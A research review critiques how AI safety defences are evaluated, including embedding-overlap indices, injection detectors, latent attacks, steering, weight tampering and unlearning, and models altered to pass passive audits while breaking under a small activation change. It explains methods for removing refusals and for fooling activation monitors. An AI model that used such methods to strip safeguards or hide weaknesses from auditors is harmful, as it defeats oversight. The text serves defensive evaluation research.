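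Displacement and recovery can be calculated quickly in the raw layer, without the map or this test. For all 48 networks, calculating the distances and neighbours took less than one minute, compared with 26 minutes for training, 35 minutes for the maps and 39 minutes for the permutation tests.

### Partial protection at the largest budget

One difference between the displacement and accuracy results remains when every network faces the same attack. Under FGSM at Extreme High, the l∞-trained network is much closer to the FGSM-trained one in displacement than in accuracy.

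| Training | Accuracy under FGSM | Normalised displacement on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.414 |
| l∞ | 19.2% | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 53.3% | 0.206 |

The l∞-trained network achieves 55% of the FGSM-trained network's reduction in displacement, but only 31% of its gain in accuracy. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that a defence's geometric benefit is not proportional to its gain in accuracy.

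Accuracy need not change in proportion to how far an attack moves the images' representations. Suppose every representation has to move 0.25 to cross the decision boundary, and the attack always moves it straight towards the boundary. Reducing the displacement from 0.414 to 0.300 then leaves accuracy at 0%, but the slightly smaller reduction from 0.300 to 0.206 raises it to 100%. Real images lie at different distances from the boundary, so accuracy changes more gradually, though still not necessarily in proportion.

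Like adversarial sparsity, displacement might therefore reveal partial progress in a defence that still fails under a strong attack, which could help a designer decide whether an idea is worth developing. Such progress would not justify using the defence against an attacker with that budget, who would still fool the l∞-trained network on about four images in five.

A curve of accuracy against attack budget might reveal the same progress without measuring the representations, because a network whose representations move less under attack should withstand a slightly larger budget. Ismalej and colleagues tested each defended network only at its own training budget, so their results can't show whether measuring displacement adds anything to such a curve.

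## Measuring overlap between harmful and harmless text embeddings

Displacement measures require a clean original for every attacked input. Many jailbreaks have no harmless original, so researchers compare groups of prompts instead. They turn each prompt into an embedding, a single representation of the whole text, and measure how close the attack prompts lie to the harmless ones. They reason that a text defence is fragile when the groups overlap, even if it classifies every prompt correctly, because a slight rewording could move an attack among the harmless prompts.

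Overlap measurements might show that the embeddings of attacks differ as a group from those of harmless text. It takes more evidence to show that this difference can identify individual attacks, and still more to show that defences with less overlap are harder to beat.

### Distance, spread and margin

Let A be the embeddings of the harmless prompts and B those of the attacks. The between-class distance D is the average distance between a prompt from A and a prompt from B, and the minimum margin δ is the distance between the closest such pair:

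$$D(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A,\,b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert_2, \qquad \delta(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\,b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert_2$$

The within-class spread is the average distance between two prompts of the same class.

Suppose the embeddings are points on a line, with harmless prompts at 0, 1 and 2 and attacks at 3, 11 and 13. The between-class distance is 8, the minimum margin is 1, and the spread is 1.3 for the harmless prompts and 6.7 for the attacks. A detector that flags everything above 2.5 classifies all six correctly, but shifting the attack at 3 by only 0.5 would let it avoid detection. Without that attack, the minimum margin would be 9.

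### Latent embedding collapse

Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, call this kind of overlap latent embedding collapse. They generated 10,000 examples each of four kinds of text. The clean examples were sentences made from templates. The prefix and suffix examples had all or part of an instruction added at the start or end. The obfuscated examples contained a random mixture of look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, emoji or punctuation noise, and fragments of instructions.

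They trained three detectors to distinguish the four classes. The detectors were from the BERT family, small language models that researchers often use to classify text. All three had an accuracy of about 99%. They also reported the distances between embeddings for one of the detectors, DistilBERT.

| Pair of prompts | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean | 1.71 | 0.84 |
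| Two obfuscated | 3.33 | 6.23 |
| Clean and obfuscated | 24.34 | 4.51 |
| Clean and suffix | 25.65 | 0.23 |
| Clean and prefix | 25.79 | 0.17 |

The minimum margin between clean and obfuscated prompts was 1.02, which is less than the average distance between two clean prompts. Mashaido and Das conclude that some obfuscated prompts lie among the clean ones even though the detectors classify them correctly, and that this high accuracy hides a fragile representation.

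The minimum is weak evidence for this, because 10,000 prompts in each class make 100 million pairs, and a single pair could account for the 1.02. The averages are more informative. If 4% of the obfuscated prompts lay inside the clean cluster and the rest formed a tight cluster about 25 units away, the clean-to-obfuscated distance would average about 24.3, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The distance between two obfuscated prompts would average about 3.3, with a standard deviation of 6.3. These are all close to the measured values, so the overlap probably involves a small group of stray prompts rather than the general instability that Mashaido and Das describe.

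The detector may have misclassified most of those stray prompts. A classifier of this kind normally computes its label from the final embedding, so it should label a prompt deep inside the clean cluster as clean. DistilBERT's error rate was 0.7%. If all the errors were obfuscated prompts, they would make up 2.8% of that class. Mashaido and Das don't say that they excluded misclassified prompts from the distance measurements, or whether they measured training or test data.

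Other obfuscated prompts that fall among the clean ones may be almost unaltered, since the obfuscation was random. If each of four kinds of alteration had an independent 55% chance, about 4% of the prompts would be left unaltered. The real probabilities are unpublished, but a detector that places an unaltered sentence among the clean ones is working properly.

The attacks in this study leave a trace that the detectors use well on prompts like those they were trained on. Readers can't rank the defences by overlap, because the study gives distances for only one detector. Mashaido and Das say that larger models don't reduce the overlap, but for the other two detectors they judged this from two-dimensional plots.

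### An attack that would settle the question

Nobody tried to exploit the overlap. To test whether it matters, an evaluator could discard the prompts that the detector misclassifies before any edits, then sort the rest by their average distance to, say, the ten nearest clean prompts. The evaluator would then attack each prompt with the same limit on edits, and count an edited prompt only if it still makes a language model follow the injected instruction. If overlap makes a detector fragile, the prompts nearest to the clean ones should get past it after fewer edits.

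The detector's own confidence might predict the same thing, so the comparison should use prompts that it classifies with equal confidence. Ranking defences would take a larger experiment, with perhaps a dozen detectors that have similar accuracy but different amounts of overlap.

A measurement of overlap would also need to include several kinds of attack. *TERM* (2026) maps the internal representations of jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B, and some families form fairly distinct clusters while others lie close to harmless prompts. The embeddings a detector uses could therefore show little overlap between harmless text and one family of attacks, but a lot of overlap with another.

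### The Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index

Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, propose a single score for a whole language model, the Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI). They embed safe, unsafe and jailbreak responses together with their prompts, using a weighted average of the model's layers. The separation between two groups is the distance between their centres μ, divided by the sum of their spreads σ, where σ is the average distance from a group's members to its centre:

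$$\mathrm{DBS}(i,j)=\frac{\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2}{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}$$

The Dunn index (DI) is the smallest distance between any two centres, divided by the largest distance between two members of the same group. AVQI combines the two, with higher values meaning greater vulnerability:

$$\mathrm{AVQI}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(\text{safe},\text{unsafe})}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{DBS}(\text{safe},\text{jailbreak})}\right)+\frac{1}{\mathrm{DI}}$$

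Khanna and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the best of their 21 models gets 0 and the worst gets 100. A score of 0 therefore means only that a model did better than the other 20.

The formula conflicts with the paper's account of good geometry, in which unsafe and jailbreak responses sit close together and far from safe ones. Suppose the safe centre is 6 units from both the unsafe and jailbreak centres, every group has a spread of 1, and the largest distance within a group is 5. If the unsafe and jailbreak centres are 5 units apart, the raw AVQI is 1/3 + 1, or 1.33. If they are 0.5 units apart, it rises to 10.33, although the safe responses are as well separated as before.

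AVQI ranks Vicuna-1.5, GPT-3.5 and a Mixtral model as the most vulnerable, and GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as among the least vulnerable. This ranking broadly fits the attack success rates that Khanna and colleagues measured with 9,000 attack prompts. They state that high AVQI values correlate strongly with vulnerability, but they give no number for the correlation, even though they had both measures for all 21 models. They also don't explain how they scored the closed models, which they ran through official interfaces that don't normally give access to activations.

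The safe examples are exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the unsafe ones come from a collection of toxic text, and the jailbreaks come from the team's own benchmark. A model could therefore separate the three groups by topic and format without representing harm, which Khanna and colleagues list as a limitation. A better test would use harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects and in the same style.

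They also trained a defence, GRACE, to push safe responses away from the other two groups. It cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna-1.5 from 64.8% to 38.7%, so it may well be useful. But the training optimised much the same distances that AVQI measures, so GRACE's lower AVQI is not independent evidence for the index. Adding the last part of the training objective lowered AVQI from 48.2 to 24.3, but the team didn't report how attack success changed at that step, which would have tested the index directly. The choice of layers had an even larger effect on AVQI, which was 58.1 for the final layer alone and 24.3 for the learned average.

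AVQI measures a difference between groups of text, and that difference may have little to do with attacks. It is designed to rank models, not to detect individual attacks, and nobody has yet shown that it ranks models better than attacking them does.

### Counting clusters and loops

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) study the shape of a whole cloud of representations. Each point is the representation of a prompt's last token at one layer. Their method, persistent homology, links every pair of points closer than some distance and then gradually increases that distance. At first every point is a separate component. As the distance grows, components merge, and some links form loops around empty gaps, which later links fill in.

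Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate components until the linking distance reaches 1, when they merge into one component with a loop around the middle. The loop disappears at 1.41, the length of the diagonals. Persistent homology records the distance at which each component or loop appears and disappears.

Fay and colleagues applied this to six models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. For each layer they studied, they drew 64 random samples of 4,096 clean inputs and 64 of inputs containing a prompt injection. The point clouds from inputs with injections were generally more spread out, so their components merged at larger distances. They also had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. In Llama 3 70B, however, the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others, and the final layer of the smallest model had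 more loops under attack.

This is good evidence of a trace, at least for that set of injections. Fay and colleagues also report that a simple classifier separated clean from attacked samples with 100% accuracy, but each item it classified was a summary of 4,096 prompts. A summary of that many prompts can reveal a difference too small to classify single prompts reliably. The 64 samples of 4,096 also came from a dataset of only about 62,000 examples, so they must share many prompts, and the classifier's test samples contained prompts from its training samples.

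A service has to judge prompts one at a time. Ordinary linear classifiers trained to do this on single representations from Mistral 7B were 87% to 99.5% accurate at the first layer, and all reached 100% by the middle layer. Persistent homology doesn't improve detection of single prompts, but it may help explain what those classifiers pick up, which is the authors' main aim.

The study also used attacks from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade a different detector based on activations. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the clean cloud had 12 loops and 64 components, while the attacked cloud had 4 loops and 50 components. Every distinct point starts as its own component, so the attacked cloud apparently had fewer points, which by itself tends to produce fewer loops. None of the attacks were designed to evade the topological measure, and the study did not compare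 defences.

### Attacks that fail can leave the clearest trace

A detector built on internal signals may work best on attacks that would fail anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five such methods and scored them separately on successful and failed prompt injections. They used AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

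| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield is a linear classifier on the last token's representation, and J-lens translates activations into words the model could produce. Both separated failed attacks from harmless prompts better than they separated successful attacks from harmless prompts. The other three separated successful attacks better. Attention Tracker, which had the highest scores on successful attacks, measures how far the model's processing shifts away from the user's instruction. This shift is closer to what an attacker needs to achieve than the presence of an injection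 in the prompt.

The successful and failed attacks were different prompts, so their wording may explain part of the gap. Even so, an evaluator who averages the distance from harmless prompts over all attacks could report a wide separation that comes mostly from failed attacks, which do no harm. Measuring the overlap for successful attacks alone would avoid this. Gupta and Tembey also cite research in which detectors of this kind had responded to a prompt's length, position or source dataset. AVQI has the same problem with its three groups of text.

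A detector's success on existing attacks doesn't show that it will work against an attacker who tries to remove the difference in embeddings it relies on. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts throughout a model's layers, but left other families of attack to future work. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that the separation can break down when attackers optimise against the detector. *PIShield* (2025) reports that its detector still missed few injections under the team's own adaptive attacks. It suggests that hiding an injection may conflict with making it work, but only stronger attacks by other teams could establish that.

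## Testing language models by changing their internal states and weights

An intervention test changes a model's activations or weights and measures how its behaviour responds, whereas comparing embeddings only reads the model's internal states. Suppose two models each refuse 100 harmful requests, so both have an attack success rate of zero. Changing the first model's activations by 2% turns most of its refusals into compliance, while the second still refuses after a change of 40%. The first model is therefore much closer to complying, although the two attack success rates are the same.

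Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, call this problem the audit gap, the difference between the safety that passive tests can certify and the vulnerability that an intervention reveals. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare intervention tests to structural engineering. Buildings have to withstand several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues think evaluators should likewise put models under more stress than prompts can apply.

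### Latent attacks, steering, patching and fine-tuning

A latent attack applies PGD inside the network. The evaluator picks a layer and searches for a small change δ to its activations h that makes a compliant answer likely:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(h+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the rest of the network, y is the opening of a compliant answer, and L is low when the model is likely to write y. Gradients are more useful for changing activations than for changing text, because activations can change by tiny amounts.

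A matched random control repeats the test with random changes of the same size. If optimised changes succeed on 60% of prompts and random ones on 2%, the model is vulnerable to changes in particular directions. If both succeed on 60%, the model is either fragile in general or complies even without changes.

Evaluators need a control with random directions because random changes can also break refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random directions, one at a time, to the activations of models that had refused all 100 test requests. The changes were half to three-quarters as large as the activations. On average, Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 4.6% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B with 3.8%. Directions that represented harmless concepts also made the Llama model comply with 4.6% of requests, though in a different layer. Without the random result,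 an evaluator might have attributed that compliance to the concepts.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates for the same two models. Random changes in each model's most vulnerable layer succeeded on 41% of requests for Llama and 45% for Qwen. Changes based on gradients succeeded on 82% and 74%, so random changes worked at least half as often. The paper also reports rates of 96% and 89% for random changes, but these count a request as broken if the attack works in any layer, which gives the attacker around 30 attempts.

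Their method scales each change to have the same mean and spread as the activations it is added to, which makes it as large as the activations, a very generous budget. Korznikov and colleagues reached only 18% on Llama with changes twice as large as the activations, although on a single request, so size doesn't explain all of the difference between the two results. The two teams also used different judges, and Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe.

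Steering adds the same direction to the activations for every prompt, with no search:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\rho\,\hat{d}$$

The direction d̂ has length 1, ρ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and γ sets the strength. If ρ is 50 and γ is 0.06, the push γρd̂ has length 3. Evaluators usually find the direction by averaging a layer's activations in two conditions, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting one average from the other. Running the test at several layers and strengths shows where the network is weak.

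Activation patching copies activations from one model into another while both process the same prompt. If a model that normally refuses a harmful prompt answers it after receiving the other model's activations, those activations were enough to cause the harmful answer. The control is to patch the model with its own activations.

The last test changes the weights. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, stops regularly to measure compliance, and records the first step t at which it reaches a threshold τ:

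$$t_\tau = \min\{t : \text{compliance}_t \ge \tau\}$$

Jiang and colleagues measure onset, the first tested step at which compliance reaches a chosen threshold, because enough harmful training breaks any small open model. If compliance is 5%, 40%, 85% and 90% after 0, 5, 10 and 15 steps, the onset for an 80% threshold is step 10.

### Three models altered to pass an audit

Jiang and colleagues asked whether a model could look as safe as another in passive tests but be much easier to break. They trained altered versions of three small safety-trained models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each altered version refuses harmful requests as the original does, but complies when a particular small change is made to the activations in one middle layer.

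The passive tests didn't reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. On 60 direct harmful requests, the altered models complied no more often than the originals. Both versions answered nearly all of 25 harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers. It worked almost perfectly on both versions.

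The interventions gave very different results for the two versions. The table shows how often each complied, except in the last row, which gives the average onset in steps.

| Test | Gemma, original | Gemma, altered | Llama, original | Llama, altered | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Random change | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
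| Latent attack of the same size | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Steering | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Patching into the original | 0% | 17% | 2% | 55% | 13% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The changes in the second, third and fourth rows were 6% as large as the activations, far smaller than those of Korznikov and Gu. At that size, random changes had little or no effect. The highest result from random changes, 12%, came from the original Qwen model, which already complied with 13% of direct requests in a separate test.

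The latent attack provides the strongest evidence in the table. The attacker knew which layer to target and how large a change to make, but had to find the direction of the change. The steering result is less surprising because the altered models were trained to comply under almost exactly this steering. Qwen is the least clear case because the latent attack succeeded against its original version on nearly half of the prompts.

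Fine-tuning broke every altered model by step 5, the first point at which Jiang and colleagues measured compliance. The harmful answers used for this fine-tuning came from the same collection as those used to build the altered models. With answers from a different collection, the altered Gemma model lasted 13.3 steps on average, compared with 20 for the original Gemma, while the altered Llama and Qwen models still broke by step 5. The altered models therefore broke earlier not only because they remembered particular examples. But building them included training them to give harmful answers under the small change, so it is not surprising that they quickly learned to give such answers without it.

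### How strong were the passive tests?

The probe was a weak test for this kind of alteration because it was designed to detect whether an answer was a refusal, and the altered models' refusals were real. Jiang and colleagues found a clear difference in the activations for the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. In the middle layer, the altered models' activations had moved at least 98% of the way from the original's average towards that of an openly harmful version. An auditor could measure this without changing the model, but would need the harmful version to know which direction to measure. More generally, training or an attack can cause a monitor that only reads activations to give wrong results.

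The jailbreak test had only 15 prompts. Five worked on the altered Llama model and none worked on the original. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, partly because the altered Gemma model did slightly better than its original. The exact p-value for Llama was 0.0625, and a sixth success would have lowered it to 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A stronger prompt attack did distinguish the two Llama versions. A gradient-guided search for a string of tokens to add to each request succeeded on 13 of 25 requests for the altered model and 4 of 25 for the original. So the audit gap on Llama comes partly from using fixed prompts instead of an attack that adapts, and an evaluator who ran a good prompt search might have found the weakness without changing the activations. Jiang and colleagues didn't run this search on the other two models.

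### The Latent Vulnerability Score

An attack success rate doesn't reflect how much change each success took. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS), which divides the loss of safety by the logarithm of the size of the change:

$$\text{LVS}(x) = \frac{\max\big(S(y)-S(y'),\,0\big)}{\log\big(1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2\big)+0.0001}$$

S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, y is the normal answer to prompt x, and y′ is the answer after the change δ. Suppose a change of length 19 lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.5. The natural logarithm of 1 + 19 is about 3.0, so the LVS is 1.5/3.0, or 0.50. If the same drop required a change of length 190, the LVS would be 0.29.

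At the targeted layer, with a very small budget, the median LVS over 24 prompts rose from 0.22 to 0.56 for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen, which is an increase by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. Qwen's increase could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the typical difference on the same prompt runs from −0.10 to 0.22.

The score has weaknesses as a general measure. If a model's activations were ten times larger, changes to them would also have to be ten times larger to do the same damage. In the example above, the model's LVS would fall from 0.50 to 0.29, although it would be just as fragile. Longer prompts also lower the score, because δ covers every token. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare LVS only between versions of the same model.

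When the permitted changes are tiny, the denominator is close to zero and the LVS can become very large. For example, a drop of 1.5 from a change of length 0.06 gives an LVS of about 26. This may be why the altered Llama model scored 25.4 at its input layer, which Jiang and colleagues dismiss as an artefact. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because its safety can hardly drop any further.

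The harmlessness model can also miss failures. In Qwen's last layer, the median LVS was 0, but a separate judge found that 25% of the attacks had succeeded. Jiang and colleagues use that judge whenever they compare optimised changes with random ones, and its success rates are easier to interpret than the LVS.

### Do released models have this weakness?

The altered models prove that a large audit gap is possible, at least against these passive tests, but not that ordinary training produces one. Jiang and colleagues looked for such a gap in four released models with safety training and in Dolphin, whose safety training had been undone. They tested each model on 60 harmful requests, using a steering direction computed from that model's own activations on harmful and harmless requests.

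| Model | No change | Latent attack | Random change | Steering | Random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Qwen was the only model on which an attack clearly beat its random control, and only under steering. It complied with 16 requests, compared with 8 for the random direction (p = 0.008). This narrowly misses the threshold of about 0.006 that a standard correction would set for eight tests (two kinds of attack on four models). Steering twice as strongly gave p = 0.001, so the effect is probably real. However, the control was a single random direction, and another might have given a different count. Dolphin shows why the control matters. The attack succeeded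 92% of the time, but random changes succeeded 87% of the time, so the 92% figure alone would overstate the attack's effect.

The row of zeros for Circuit Breakers isn't good evidence that the model is safe. *The Attacker Moves Second* beat this defence with prompts in every case it tested, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) broke the released Circuit Breakers version of Llama 3 8B by tampering. The latent attack may have had the wrong objective. It tries to make the model open its answer with agreement, whereas Circuit Breakers disrupts the harmful content that would follow.

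### Safeguards under fine-tuning and weight edits

Other researchers use interventions to test safeguards that developers propose. Che and colleagues tested unlearning, training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives the accuracy of the original model and four of the methods on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

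| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR (the Circuit Breakers method) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RR appeared to have removed nearly all of the knowledge when tested only with prompts, but tampering brought most of it back. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, which is very little for relearning the subject, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. TAR resisted tampering best, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78.

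Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each attack and accepted only those that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that badly might agree to a harmful request but be of little use to the attacker.

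Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1, under at least one attack. How well a defence works depends heavily on the attacker's budget. A tuned version of the defence Booster reduced the harmfulness score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker had at most 64 steps and 2% of the training data was harmful. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the tuned defences in that experiment got the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other teams could confirm resistance to several hundred at most.

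A safeguard that resists fine-tuning may still fail against another intervention. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM, both designed to survive harmful fine-tuning, by editing the weights to remove the direction associated with refusal, without any training. On one set of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, this raised attack success from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with neither defence.

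In these figures, a request counts as broken if any of 96 edits works. A single edit chosen in advance using other prompts still succeeded 58% of the time with SEAM, but only 6% with TAR. The evidence against SEAM is therefore much stronger. With TAR, most of the increase came from repeated attempts, which also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

Much larger models have this weakness too. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) applied an edit of this kind to an open model with 320 billion parameters. The model's refusal rate fell by 41 to 89 percentage points, with no detectable loss on four capability tests. Some refusals survived every version of the edit, and the paper could not explain why. Removing one direction may not be enough on every model, because research cited in *Fool's Gold* (2026) found that refusal in newer models involves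 several directions. *Fool's Gold* also notes that tampering studies rarely state whether the model reasoned before answering, although this affects the results.

Filtering the training data has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. A short attack cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. But the filtered models could use hazardous information given in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

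Steps are a poor unit for comparing these studies because the amount of data per step varies so much. Jiang and colleagues used four examples per step, so their altered models broke after 20 examples and the most resistant original model after about 100. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 much longer passages per step, which comes to 160,000 passages, or about 300 million tokens, over 10,000 steps. The learning rate and the threshold for failure also affect the count. An attacker can easily collect 20 or 100 examples, so that difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Needing 300 million tokens rather than 100 examples, however, could determine whether an attack is worth attempting.

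### Attackers without access to the weights

Most attackers can't change a model's internal states or weights. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can send prompts but can't add a vector to its activations. A developer might reasonably object that a model shouldn't fail an audit because of an attack that no customer could carry out. Jiang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their audit is for people with access to the model's internals, and they don't claim that prompts alone could exploit every weakness it finds.

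The objection doesn't apply to openly released models. Anyone who downloads the weights can edit or retrain them, and the developer can't recall the copies or put a filter in front of them, so tampering belongs in the threat model as much as prompts do. It may also belong there for a closed model if the company lets customers fine-tune it, or if someone could steal the weights.

A company can also weaken its own model's refusals by steering it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests normally and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". The paper links such effects to overlap between the steering direction and the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap for the harmful directions they checked, so looking for overlap may miss some dangerous cases. *Steering Externalities*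 (2026) finds that steering a model to be more helpful or to follow a format can also weaken its refusals, and recommends attacking the steered model before release.

For other closed models, the case for intervention tests depends on whether they predict the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of their five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. It did at least as well as secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand prompt attacks too. But a model that withstands prompt attacks may still fail under fine-tuning, as RR did. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and most were successive snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases.

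Simple prompts may rank ordinary models as well as embedding attacks do. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 open models with six prompt methods that made 727 attempts per request, then looked for a faster test that would rank the models in the same order. Across model families, an attack on the embeddings of the prompt's tokens had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full set of attacks. Sending the harmful requests unaltered had a correlation of 0.94, provided there were at least 50 of them. This took about one second per request, while the full set of attacks took almost half an hour.

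This shortcut works only if a model's refusals of plain requests reflect its resistance to attack, and training can change that. Jiang and colleagues' altered Llama model refused all 60 direct requests, while the original model answered one, so the shortcut would have ranked the altered model as slightly safer. But under the prompt search, the altered model failed about three times as often as the original.

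## Whether geometric measures predict resistance to attack

A geometric measure is useful for evaluating defences if it predicts the outcome of a strong attack that was not used to calculate it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) similarly judges measures such as CKA by how well they correlate with differences in what networks can do. In robustness research, a measure might predict which of several models will best withstand an attack, or which images a single model will misclassify first under attack, but a measure that predicts one well may be useless for the other.

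### CLEVER and the staircase

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, which estimates how far an image lies from the decision boundary without attacking it. Suppose a network scores "cat" 3.0 points above "dog" for a picture. If no change to the picture can reduce that lead by more than 10 points per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the picture at least 0.3 units to close the gap. For an image x that the network puts in class c, the general formula is:

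$$\beta(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

The function f gives the class scores, and L_j is the largest gradient size of the predicted class's lead over class j within a chosen radius of x. If L_j is exact, no change to x that is smaller than β(x) and within that radius can alter the predicted class.

Nobody can check the gradient at every point, so CLEVER samples it. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and kept the largest gradient from each batch. They then fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and used the curve's upper end as L_j. This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and wrong class, so CLEVER doesn't save computation at these settings, although the team later used as few as 20,000 gradients.

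"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" compared CLEVER with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest L2 change. The comparison covered two defences. Defensive distillation retrains a network on its own output probabilities, and bounded ReLU caps the activations.

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average change the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
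| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.130 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 |
| MNIST, undefended | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 0.833 | 1.337 |

On CIFAR-10, CLEVER ranked the three networks in the same order as the attack. On MNIST, bounded ReLU raised the CLEVER score by 16%, but the attack needed a smaller change than before. The mismatch was worse when the attacker had to reach the least likely class. The bounded ReLU network then had an average CLEVER score of 3.312, although the attack succeeded with an average change of 2.349, which couldn't happen if the score were a true lower bound on the change needed.

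A higher score doesn't mean the defence is strong either. Another attack fooled the distilled CIFAR-10 network on every image with an average L-infinity change of 0.024, less than the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031).

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how the estimate can fail completely. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network g:

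$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With c = 255, h only rounds each pixel to one of the levels computers already use, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But h is a staircase function, flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output never changed.

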